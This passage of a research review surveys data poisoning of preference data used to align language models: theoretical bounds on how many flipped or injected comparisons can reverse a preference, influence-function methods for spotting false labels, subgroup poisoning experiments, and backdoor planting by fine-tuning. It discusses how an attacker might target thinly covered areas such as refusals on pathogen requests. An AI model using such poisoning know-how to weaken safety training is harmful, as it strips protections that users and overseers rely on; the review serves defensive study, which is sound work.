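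The same data could then arise in two ways: either the records are accurate and the rarely tried action is good, or the attacker has made a bad action look good. Whichever conclusion the learner reaches, it is wrong in one of the two cases. The result holds even if the learner chooses in advance how much data to collect on each pair, so spreading data evenly reduces the worst-case error but cannot eliminate it. In ordinary robust statistics, by contrast, the error need not grow with the number of features. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to estimate many separate quantities from one mixed dataset, which lets an attacker target one of them.

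They also proved how well a suitable method can do. Let $\xi$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much data there is in the least-covered direction. If every area had its own feature, $\xi$ would simply be the rarest area's share of the dataset. Leaving out constants and the number of steps, the guarantee has the form

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\xi\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}$$

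for a dataset of size $N$. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so a developer who keeps collecting data with the same mix of subjects and the same corrupted fraction is left with an error of $\varepsilon/\xi$. In the case of separate areas, that ratio is the familiar local share when the attacker puts everything in the rarest area. The guarantee says nothing once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\xi$, because the attacker could then corrupt all the data there.

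Often the data leave some areas out completely, so $\xi$ is zero. A weaker guarantee is still possible if the data cover whatever a good policy would do. This guarantee depends on the relative condition number. In a simple problem, that number is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a situation–action pair and how often the pair appears in the data, which is close to the ratio $f/p$ above. The guarantee also requires the learner to be pessimistic, marking down actions for which it has little data, and the learner must know $\varepsilon$ to decide how much to mark them down.

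That last requirement is unavoidable. Without full coverage, no method can both learn the best policy from enough clean data and remain reliable when an unknown fraction of the data may be corrupt. Suppose 1% of the records concern some action and all of them praise it. A learner that does well on clean data has to treat those records as accurate, yet an attacker able to corrupt 1% of the data could have written them all. A developer who doesn't know how many labels might be false faces the same dilemma in a rare area of a preference dataset.

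### The same bounds for comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) extended these guarantees to preference data. The attacker can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, changing the labels, the trajectories or both. With full coverage, the error is again roughly $\varepsilon/\xi$, if $\xi$ is at least $5\varepsilon$. In the counting model, that condition would allow only about ten false labels in the area of 50 comparisons, although it would take twenty flips to produce a tie there.

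Coverage has a stricter meaning for comparisons, because the bound on the reward model depends on the difference between the features of the two responses compared. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of responses about a subject and still have few comparisons that cover the relevant choice. For example, most comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF are between two unsafe responses, so they don't cover the choice between a safe response and an unsafe one.

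The guarantees weaken sharply when coverage is incomplete. One version of the bound includes the fourth root of the poison rate $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01%. A different assumption about coverage improves this to the square root, which is 0.01. Constants and other factors multiply both numbers, so neither is an estimate of the actual loss, but they show why a tiny poison rate is not reassuring on its own.

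These guarantees apply to specially designed methods, one of which repeatedly discards the comparisons that fit worst. Ordinary reward-model training could do worse. The proofs also assume that rewards are linear in fixed features. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid-world, leaving language models to future work.

### The cost of imposing a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many comparisons an attacker must inject to make training produce a policy of their choosing across all situations, a more ambitious goal than reversing one preference. It assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the training process and can write a comparison with any feature difference.

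For both RLHF and DPO, they found an upper bound on the number of false comparisons needed that grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. This fits the counting model, where the number of injections is also proportional to $n$, but here $n$ is the whole dataset. A policy that differs from the honest one in a single area should need far fewer injections if that area has its own features, because the honest comparisons elsewhere do not counteract the change.

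For RLHF with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the upper bound on the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs rises steeply as coverage gets worse. This doesn't show that thin coverage makes poisoning harder, because the bound gives a number that is certainly enough, and an attack may succeed with far fewer.

The case with no honest data is more informative, because for DPO the upper and lower bounds have the same form. Ignoring the tolerance for near misses, the number of comparisons is about

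$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\big\|\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\big\|^{2}$$

where $\theta^{\dagger}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and reference policies and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. With $\lambda=1$, a target at distance 1 takes about 4 comparisons and a target at distance 10 takes about 360. So one label can set the direction in an empty area, but moving the policy a long way from a well-anchored reference takes many more. When honest data exist, the lower bound subtracts their number and is often zero or negative. Nika and colleagues therefore leave open the question a defender would most like to settle, which is the fewest injected comparisons that could work against a large dataset.

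### Minimum flips and certificates for DPO

For label flips there is a more useful lower bound. Yang and colleagues, whose definitions of flips and injections appeared earlier, studied log-linear DPO, in which the policy's log-probabilities depend on fixed features in a linear way. They showed that flipping a comparison shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector,

$$\beta\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

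where $\psi$ is the list of features and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the originally preferred and rejected responses. The shift is the same at every point in training. For training to settle on a target policy, the shifts from all the flips must add up to cancel $g^{\dagger}$, the gradient of the honest loss at that policy. No single shift is longer than $2\beta$, so the number of flips must be at least

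$$\frac{\|g^{\dagger}\|}{2\beta}$$

The counting model is the special case in which the area has its own feature, with a value of 1 for the safe response and −1 for the unsafe one, and there is no regularization. At a tie, the honest gradient has length $\beta n(2q-1)$, and the bound becomes $n(2q-1)/2$. For the area with 50 comparisons, the bound is 20 flips, which matches the table.

This bound assumes that all the shifts point in the same useful direction. When they don't, an attacker needs more flips. Yang's team used this to derive certificates, which are conditions that guarantee no attack with $K$ flips can reach the target. One certificate uses the largest absolute similarity $\mu$ between any two shifts, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Suppose each shift has length at most 1 and the attacker must cancel a gradient of length 10. The certificate rules out attacks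 with up to 99 flips if $\mu=0$, up to 27 if $\mu=0.1$, and up to 9 if $\mu=1$.

This is a problem for narrow areas, because comparisons about one subject probably have similar features, so flips there would tend to push in the same direction. The certificate is also fragile on large datasets, because $\mu$ is a maximum over all pairs and a single pair of near-duplicates can bring it close to 1. A developer would need a separate certificate for each target policy, and there are countless harmful ones. Failing to get a certificate doesn't mean an attack exists.

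Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang's team designed two approximate searches, one for small sets of comparisons and a greedy one for larger sets. In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford dataset, both searches recovered the same seven flips, and the policy retrained with those flips ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But the researchers had built the target from those seven flips, so they knew that an attack existed. The test confirms that the mathematics works but provides little evidence about how easily someone could reach a target chosen for its harm.

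A later paper by the same three researchers, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, gives a limit on how far up to $K$ flips can move a policy trained with a more robust version of DPO. The limit is $\Delta/m$, where $\Delta$ combines the flips' remaining effect with the error that the defence introduces, and $m$ shrinks in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance. Poor coverage makes that eigenvalue smaller, so here too the same number of flips can have a larger effect.

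Adding a pull of strength $\lambda$ toward the reference policy changes the limit to

$$\frac{\Delta+\lambda R}{m+\lambda}$$

where $R$ is the furthest that training can move from the reference. If $\Delta=0.001$, $m=0.0005$ and $R=1$, the limit is 2 without the pull and 1.33 with $\lambda=0.001$. The term $\lambda R$ is the price, since the pull also resists honest comparisons. In experiments on three preference datasets, the regularized defences stayed closer than ordinary DPO to the clean policy when 20% to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defences could do more harm than the attack. Those experiments measured the policy across held-out prompts in general, where a reversed preference in one rare area would barely register.

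### When comparisons share features

Shared features protected a thin area in the earlier example, but they can also reduce the number of labels an attacker needs to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models with fixed features. If a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different labelings lead to the same trained reward model. An attacker who has one working set of flips can look for a smaller set with the same effect.

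They started with the flips from RLHFPoison, which reversed 5% of labels to lengthen a model's answers, and trained whole language models by DPO. Their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000. The models still gave longer answers than a clean model, though on HH-RLHF the effect was weaker than with the full set of flips. They also tried a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, with a fifth set aside for testing. There, every model had more features than there were training comparisons, and the method removed no flips.

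Kusaka and colleagues also proved that adding features never reduces the number of false labels needed to make a given change to the rewards, and suggest that models with more features are more robust. This holds only if the attacker's target is fixed. A reward model with richer features can distinguish pathogen requests from other dangerous ones, which gives an attacker a narrower target that a cruder model could not have learned. Comparisons on weapons and fraud would then give less protection to the preference about pathogens, and its effective coverage would fall toward the small number of comparisons that are directly about pathogens.

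Training usually changes the features as well as the weights on them, and the theory gives much weaker assurance in this setting. In the worst case that Kusaka's team analysed, the features change in the attacker's favour and the minimum number of flips drops further. But several reward models may then fit the poisoned data equally well, and whether the attack works depends on which one training produces.

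## Measuring the influence of a single comparison

An influence function estimates how much a trained model would change if one training item counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find data points that distort a fitted model, and machine learning researchers later adapted it to neural networks. The counting model's main prediction is that a false label has a larger effect where honest labels are few, and influence functions offer a way to test this on reward models whose areas overlap.

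### From one label to the test loss

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) gives a short derivation. Training ends at the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the total loss. At $\theta^*$, the gradients of all the training items, which show how each item would change the parameters, add up to zero.

Now give one item $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the other items push back equally hard. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how quickly that resistance grows in each direction. The shift is therefore about

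$$\hat\theta-\theta^* \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

To find the effect on a test item $t$, multiply the shift by the gradient of the test loss:

$$I(z,t) = -\nabla\ell(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

This estimates how much the loss on $t$ would rise if the training data contained one more copy of $z$. A positive value means that $z$ makes the model worse on $t$.

The Hessian is a sum over training items, so the curvature along a direction is high when thousands of items contribute to it, and one more item hardly moves the parameters that way. Where few items contribute, the curvature is low and its inverse is large, so a single item can move the parameters much further.

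This is easy to check in the counting model, where each area has one parameter, the gap between the safe and unsafe responses' scores. The gap is 2.20 when 90% of labels are correct. At that gap, the gradient of the loss on a false label has magnitude 0.9, and each comparison adds $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ to the Hessian.

| | Area of 50 comparisons | Area of 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 4.5 | 1,800 |
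| Estimated fall in the gap from one added false label | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| Actual fall after retraining | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| Estimated rise in loss on an honest test comparison in that area | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

The false label has 400 times as much influence in the small area, which is exactly the ratio of the two areas' sizes.

Real areas share parameters. Suppose a reward model has a parameter $a$ for the lead that refusals get on all dangerous requests, and a parameter $b$ that adjusts this lead for pathogens alone. It trains on 50 comparisons about pathogens and 5,000 about other dangers, with 90% of labels correct in both groups. A penalty of $5b^2$ discourages it from treating pathogens as an exception. At the minimum, $a$ is 2.20, $b$ is zero, and the Hessian is

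$$H=\begin{pmatrix}454.5 & 4.5\\ 4.5 & 14.5\end{pmatrix}$$

One added false label about pathogens lowers the refusals' lead on pathogen requests by 0.063, about a third of the fall in the isolated area of 50. A false label about another danger lowers the lead on requests about other dangers by 0.002. Related data thus removes much of the rare label's extra influence, but the pathogen label still lowers the lead in its own area about 30 times as much as the other label does in its area. The pathogen label changes almost nothing but $b$, so it lowers the lead on other dangerous requests by only 0.0014.

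Without the parameter $b$, a false label about pathogens would have no more influence than any other. Each item in a small group is therefore influential only if the group also differs from the rest of the data in a way the model can represent. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) similarly defines rare data by how atypical it is, not just by how often it occurs.

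### Influence studies of reward models

Influence functions can be very good at finding false labels on simple images. Jørgensen's team trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. A suitable threshold on the influence scores flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

Influence is harder to measure for preference data, partly because the models are so large. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Llama-3-8B by adjusting 42 million added parameters. The full Hessian for those parameters would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation, DataInf, which needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons,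 compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then measured each comparison's influence on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was concise, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which it was objective.

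A flipped label had a more harmful influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance is 50%. Other scoring methods, such as distance from the validation data, reached about 60%. At the same false alarm rate, influence scores also identified more flipped labels than GPT-4o did when asked which response was more helpful. These results are still far from the near-perfect separation on digits.

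The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 comparisons in the original dataset with the most harmful scores on the concise validation set. The checkers judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100. Deleting everything with a harmful score would therefore also remove many good labels.

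Min's team then tried using influence to guide a labeller. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 comparisons, and a novice, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob used the wrong weights. Adjusting his weights according to which of his labels helped or hurt on Alice's comparisons raised his agreement with her by 15.8%, but the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. The simulation gave Alice and Bob the same individual scores, which real labellers may also disagree about.

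Removing harmful comparisons may improve a reward model only slightly. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They scored each comparison by its average influence on 100 validation comparisons, removed the worst tenth and retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000 comparisons. A simpler score that leaves out the Hessian was no better than random at finding harmful comparisons, though it was better at finding helpful ones. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful comparisons lie where the loss curves steeply, so a method that ignores curvature misses them.

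Larger gains are possible when the aim is to remove one specific behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri investigated why an open model, OLMo 2 7B, began after DPO to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They used the model's internal activations to search for training comparisons in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one in the same way that the model's answers after DPO differed from its answers before. In the top-ranked comparisons, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

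Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 comparisons and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. This was more than Xiao and Aranguri got with a gradient-based influence method, although that method did better when they removed the smallest number of comparisons. The result ties a specific failure to real preference data, but because 30,000 comparisons are 8% of the dataset, it is not evidence that a handful of labels caused the failure.

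### Rare items in image classifiers

The best evidence that rare items are influential comes from experiments on images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested a theory that Feldman had proposed the year before. According to the theory, natural data contains many rare subgroups, each with only a few examples, and a model can do well on a subgroup only by memorizing those examples. But a useful rare example can look statistically the same as a mislabelled one, so a model that memorizes one will also memorize the other.

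Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured influence without computing a Hessian. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. The image's influence on a test image was the difference between the two groups in the share of networks that classified the test image correctly.

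They looked for memorized training images that raised the networks' chance of classifying some test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,462 affected test images, only 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. Some of the strongest links were between near-duplicate images, which would exaggerate how far one label's effect reaches.

The effects were very local. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures, removing all the training images with this kind of influence lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. If preference data behaves the same way, a few false labels could greatly reduce accuracy in one area while barely changing overall accuracy.

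Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. They found 38 strongly memorized images, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization was apparently already in the features, so an analysis that assumes fixed features, as most of the theories in the previous section do, could miss much of a rare label's effect.

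In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) tested what a network can learn from an image that appears only once. The network saw three images at a time, mostly handwritten digits, and had to predict the sum of their values. The training data also included ten characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and shown exactly once. At test time, two of these characters appeared together, which never happened in training.

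A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, a form of regularization that kept it from memorizing, its test loss was 2.87, although its training loss barely rose. The network could evidently learn a character's value from one appearance and use it in a new setting. It would presumably have learned and reused a false value just as easily, and Zhou and colleagues note that memorizing mislabelled rare items can do harm. But a network that processed the three images together had a loss of about 23 with or without memorization, so the architecture matters too.

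For a simple linear model, they also proved a bound on the error for a rare feature. The bound grows with label noise and shrinks as more training items contain the feature. This agrees with the influence formula, although the experiment measured test loss, not influence.

### Common and rare prompts

A limited search found no reward-model study that compares influence between common and rare kinds of prompts. The claim that one label has an unusually large influence on a reward model in a thinly covered area is therefore an inference from the formula and from results on image classifiers.

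Fein and Aranguiz-Dias could not have made the comparison, because they discarded the original posts and trained only on the summaries. Min's team used conversations that vary in subject, but their method would tend to hide the effect.

One is that they averaged influence over a validation set. If that set has the same mix of subjects as the training data, a rare subject's small share of the set cancels out the extra influence of its false labels, much as it did for the number of conversations affected per false label. In the counting model, a false label in either area raises the average loss by 0.00001, even though a false label in the small area does 400 times as much damage to requests in its own area.

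The other reason is that many studies approximate influence by the dot product of the two gradients, leaving out the Hessian to save computation. This discards the information about how many other items share a direction. With the same validation set, the false label in the small area would score as only one four-hundredth as harmful under the dot product as the one in the large area. DataInf keeps some information about curvature, but in the counting model its estimate of how far a false label moves the gap would be at most about 1.25 times as large for the small area as for the large one, when the true ratio is 400.

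A fair comparison would need a separate validation set for each kind of request and either a close approximation to the Hessian or actual retraining. The validation sets might not have to be large, since Min's team detected biased labels with as few as 50 validation comparisons, but they do have to resemble the training data. When the team took its validation set from a different preference dataset, the detection score for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

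A poorly chosen validation set can also make harmful data look helpful. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 comparisons by how much they seemed to help on a validation set, divided them into thirds by score, and continued DPO training on each third. The middle third worked best. Training on the highest-scoring third greatly improved results on a few comparisons but worsened them on many others, which suggests that the scores had overfitted to the validation set. The scores also depended on the model, and some comparisons that helped one model harmed another.

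### Approximation errors and group effects

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction and that the change in the comparison's weight is small. Large networks seldom meet the first two conditions, and retraining thousands of times to check the estimates takes too much computation. Min and colleagues could not compare their scores with exact ones, and the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the square of a layer's size. The formula also describes only one set of parameters. Research reviewed in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) found that networks repeatedly forget and relearn rare examples during training, so a rare label's score might depend heavily on when it is measured.

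Influence scores can also pick up irrelevant similarities. *Concept Influence*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, found that traditional influence functions often highlighted training data about law or tax just because those words appeared in the prompt.

Attacks use many false labels, and adding up their individual influences can give a badly wrong total. In the counting model's area of 50 comparisons, the estimate of 0.20 per label implies that 11 injected comparisons would bring the safe and unsafe responses level. It takes 40, because later false labels reduce the gap between the responses by less.

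Redundancy can also make each item look unimportant. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove behaviours from OLMo models by filtering their supervised fine-tuning data. For most behaviours, no method of choosing what to remove did better than random removal, not even one that approximated the Hessian more carefully. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, so other data evidently supported the behaviour.

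Conversely, items that do little separately can be powerful together. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning. With the same model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned items, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned items they used.

In one test, researchers used a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests and compared sets of four poisoned items. The set of the four items that were most effective individually succeeded 49% of the time. Four copies of the best item never succeeded. A set built by repeatedly adding whichever item helped most succeeded 76% of the time, though its first two items had achieved nothing by themselves.

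Influence scores cannot represent such interactions, and they were a poor guide for the attacker. Muhamed's team gave three selection methods 1,500 trial runs each and averaged the results over three backdoors. Choosing sets by influence led to a success rate of 56%, no better than the best of 1,500 random sets. A method that learned from the results of whole sets reached 77%. On a smaller model, a larger pool of candidate items let the influence method find sets with higher influence scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

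Muhamed and colleagues did not test preference data, where the interactions may be weaker or stronger. If they are similar, a lucky choice of labels could easily look like an effect of coverage in an experiment that poisons just one random set of labels in a common area and one in a rare area.

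## Experiments that corrupt labels on one group or topic

Influence scores only estimate the result of retraining. A more direct test is to corrupt the labels on one group of inputs, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does on that group. Most such experiments use classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as toxic and non-toxic comments. The attacks need no trigger, because they target ordinary inputs that people would submit anyway.

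### Attacks on groups of ordinary inputs

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) set out the usual way to measure such attacks. Target damage is the drop in accuracy on the chosen group, and collateral damage is the drop on everything else. An attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage, so that overall accuracy looks normal.

They formed groups either from annotations, such as age and race, or by clustering the inputs into 100 groups. They then added new items from one group with a wrong label. Each attack added half as many false items as the group had honest ones, an equal number, or twice as many, which gives local shares of 33%, 50% and 67%. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit clusters.

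| Data | Parameters trained | 33% false | 50% false | 67% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fewer | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | More | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Fewer | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | More | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Fewer | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | More | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Census records (Adult) | Fewer | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

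The experiments used few poisoned items. On faces, an average of 38 false items, about 0.5% of the training set, lowered the larger model's accuracy by 38.5 points on the five groups and by 2.9 points on other faces. The table covers only the worst-hit groups, so typical damage was lower.

If every honest label were correct and the model learned about each group separately, accuracy would hold up until corrupted labels made up 50% of a group's labels, and then collapse. In the experiments, accuracy began to fall earlier, but no group fell to zero even at 67%. Some members of a group are apparently much easier to corrupt than others.

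At a given local share, the size of the group seemed to matter little, which agrees with the counting model. Jagielski's team divided 25,000 photographs into between 50 and 400 clusters, so the average group ranged from 500 images to about 60, and found little significant difference. But damage to very small groups is hard to measure. With 400 clusters, some had no test images. Among the annotated groups of faces, accuracy fell most for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60. It fell by exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes, which probably means the group had only a few test images.

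How the researchers defined a group mattered more. When they clustered photographs by the activations in the network's last layer, the five worst-hit groups lost 32.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 when they clustered by raw pixels. Clusters were also nearly always easier to corrupt than annotated groups. An attacker interested in pathogens would choose the topic by its meaning, and the attack might work less well if the model doesn't represent requests about pathogens as a distinct group.

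Jagielski's team also tried an existing attack that uses 500 altered images to change a model's answers on 30 chosen images. It succeeded on 13.4% of the chosen images when all 30 came from one cluster, but on only 7.2% when they were random images of the same class. Similar targets are easier to corrupt together, presumably because each poisoned item affects several of them.

### Group size and resistance from other data

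Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, investigated why some groups are easier to attack than others. They used linear classifiers and a stronger attack, which chooses the features of the injected items as well as their labels. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of injected items that made the model misclassify half the group, divided by the size of the whole clean training set. Because they did not divide by the size of the group, the measure should have been higher for large groups if those groups needed more injected items.

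Neither group size nor the clean model's accuracy on the group correlated significantly with difficulty, either in 12,317 groups from artificial datasets or in 2,736 groups of people from the Adult census data.

The best predictor was what Rose and colleagues call the model loss difference. To calculate it, they looked for a model that gets at least half of the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible, and measured how much worse it fits than the normal model. When the difference is small, a model can be wrong about the group without being wrong about much else, but when it is large, honest data outside the group makes the attack harder. This is similar to effective coverage, in which comparisons on other subjects protect an area that has few of its own.

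In one artificial dataset, two groups were similar in size, lay about equally far from the classifier's decision boundary and were both classified perfectly, yet corrupting one took only half as many poisoned items as corrupting the other. Similarly sized groups in the Adult data also differed. Corrupting the group of female clerical workers listed as "not in family" took injected items equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100, while corrupting the group listed as "unmarried" took 2%, or about 300.

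Group size may have mattered so little because the models were linear. The Adult model had only 57 input features, so it could not learn a separate rule for each of thousands of groups. To change its answers on one group, an attacker had to move a boundary that also affected many other people, whose honest labels counteracted the change. The group's own labels probably contributed little to this resistance. A large reward model is much more flexible, so the result may not apply to it.

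Rose's team also found some evidence that groups with divided labels are easier to attack. Among selected groups of similar size, attacks were easier when more people with the same characteristics had the opposite label. But groups that matched on this measure still varied widely in how hard they were to attack.

### Larger models and the smallest groups

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments, mostly on neural networks. They flipped existing labels in proportion to the size of the target group, usually half or two thirds of its labels. Damage was greater in larger models. With two thirds of the labels flipped, damage to the target group was 89% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on census records, 45% higher on internet comments and 22% higher on photographs of celebrities.

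Group size predicted vulnerability here, but the smallest groups were unexpectedly the hardest to corrupt. Even in the stronger attacks, average target damage on them was only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. This looks like evidence against the idea that thin coverage helps an attacker.

But the attacks on large groups also used far more false labels. Consider two groups of non-toxic comments, with two thirds of the labels flipped in each:

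| Group | Comments | Flips | Average drop in accuracy | Drop per 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Buddhists | 314 | 209 | 48 points | 23 points |
| About other religions | 5,541 | 3,694 | 79 points | 2 points |

Each flip in the smaller group did about eleven times as much damage within that group, so an attacker with a limited number of false labels would have good reason to target it. On the smallest groups, however, the attack largely failed, even with 67% of their labels flipped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model did not generalize the false labels to the whole group. It presumably kept applying what it had learned from the roughly 269,000 other comments.

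A larger model may be able to treat a smaller group as an exception. On the same 314 comments about Buddhists, target damage was 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest language model in the study, and 82 points for BERT Medium. If this trend continues, reward models with billions of parameters could be vulnerable in much narrower areas, but the experiments did not include models close to that size.

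The type of group may matter too. For a group making up 3% of the training set, damage to the largest model reached about 80 points on census records, 35 on comments and 25 on photographs. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that groups are easier to corrupt when their defining features are explicit in the input, as in a census record, than when the model has to infer them from a picture. By that reasoning, requests that name a particular pathogen or software tool might be easier to single out than requests that share only a vague intention.

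### Differences hidden by average success rates

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the narrowest possible target, a single test image. The attacks altered training images imperceptibly and left their labels correct. They could usually alter up to 1% of the whole training set, regardless of how many images in it resembled the target.

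In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model assign each of 100 pictures of planes to each of nine wrong classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but few had a success rate close to that average. About 59% of the combinations of picture and class succeeded in every trial, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

To predict which images would be vulnerable, Xu's team trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each image correctly throughout training. The attack success rate was 47% for the planes that the models classified most consistently and 94% for those they classified least consistently. The model's confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor. In one test, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on images with final confidence near 100% but a less consistent history, compared with 47% for images with a consistent history.

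This method separates extremes well but is less useful in between. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the same attack's success was only −0.14. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 500 training images per class, where the least consistent images were sometimes the hardest to corrupt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models that had not learned the classes well enough to give a clear signal. A developer might have the same problem in an area with little preference data.

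These differences complicate any test of thin coverage. A model is likely to be uncertain about topics on which it has little data, and an attack might succeed there because of that uncertainty or because there are few honest labels to counteract the false ones. An experiment that only compared a rare topic with a common one could not separate the two effects.

### Flips on one topic in preference data

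Entezami and Naseh's simulated RLHF platform is the attack on preference data closest to these classifier experiments. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF and used a classifier to find the quarter, about 1,550, that contained hate speech. They then flipped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those comparisons, so they set the attack's size as a share of the topic rather than of the whole dataset.

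The two reward models were small and not very accurate even without poisoning. The accuracy of the one based on DistilBERT on HH-RLHF's test comparisons fell from 65.7% to 63.7% with a quarter of the hate speech labels flipped, and to 59.1% with all of them flipped. The accuracy of the one based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4% with all of them flipped. On a separate set of texts related to hate speech, the poisoned models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones.

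Entezami and Naseh next used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 and had a clean reward model score the results. Flipping a quarter of the topic's labels was enough to shift the scores noticeably, usually downward. The form of the shift varied, and the largest model's scores moved toward zero.

The counting model helps explain why flipping a quarter of the labels could be enough. If 90% of the honest labels are correct, flipping a random quarter of them leaves 70% correct. The right response still scores higher, but the predicted gap between the two responses falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

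This experiment doesn't show whether concentrating the flips on one topic helped. It included no test with the same number of flips spread over all topics, and no separate accuracy figure for comparisons without hate speech. The topic wasn't thinly covered either, since even the smallest attack used nearly 400 flips, or 6% of the dataset. Entezami and Naseh suggest varying the topic's share of the data in future work.

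At the other extreme, some of the false facts in Hillel and colleagues' experiments concerned things that do not exist, such as an imaginary animal called a wag, so no honest data could contradict those claims. In one test, the researchers put the false examples directly into the training set, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

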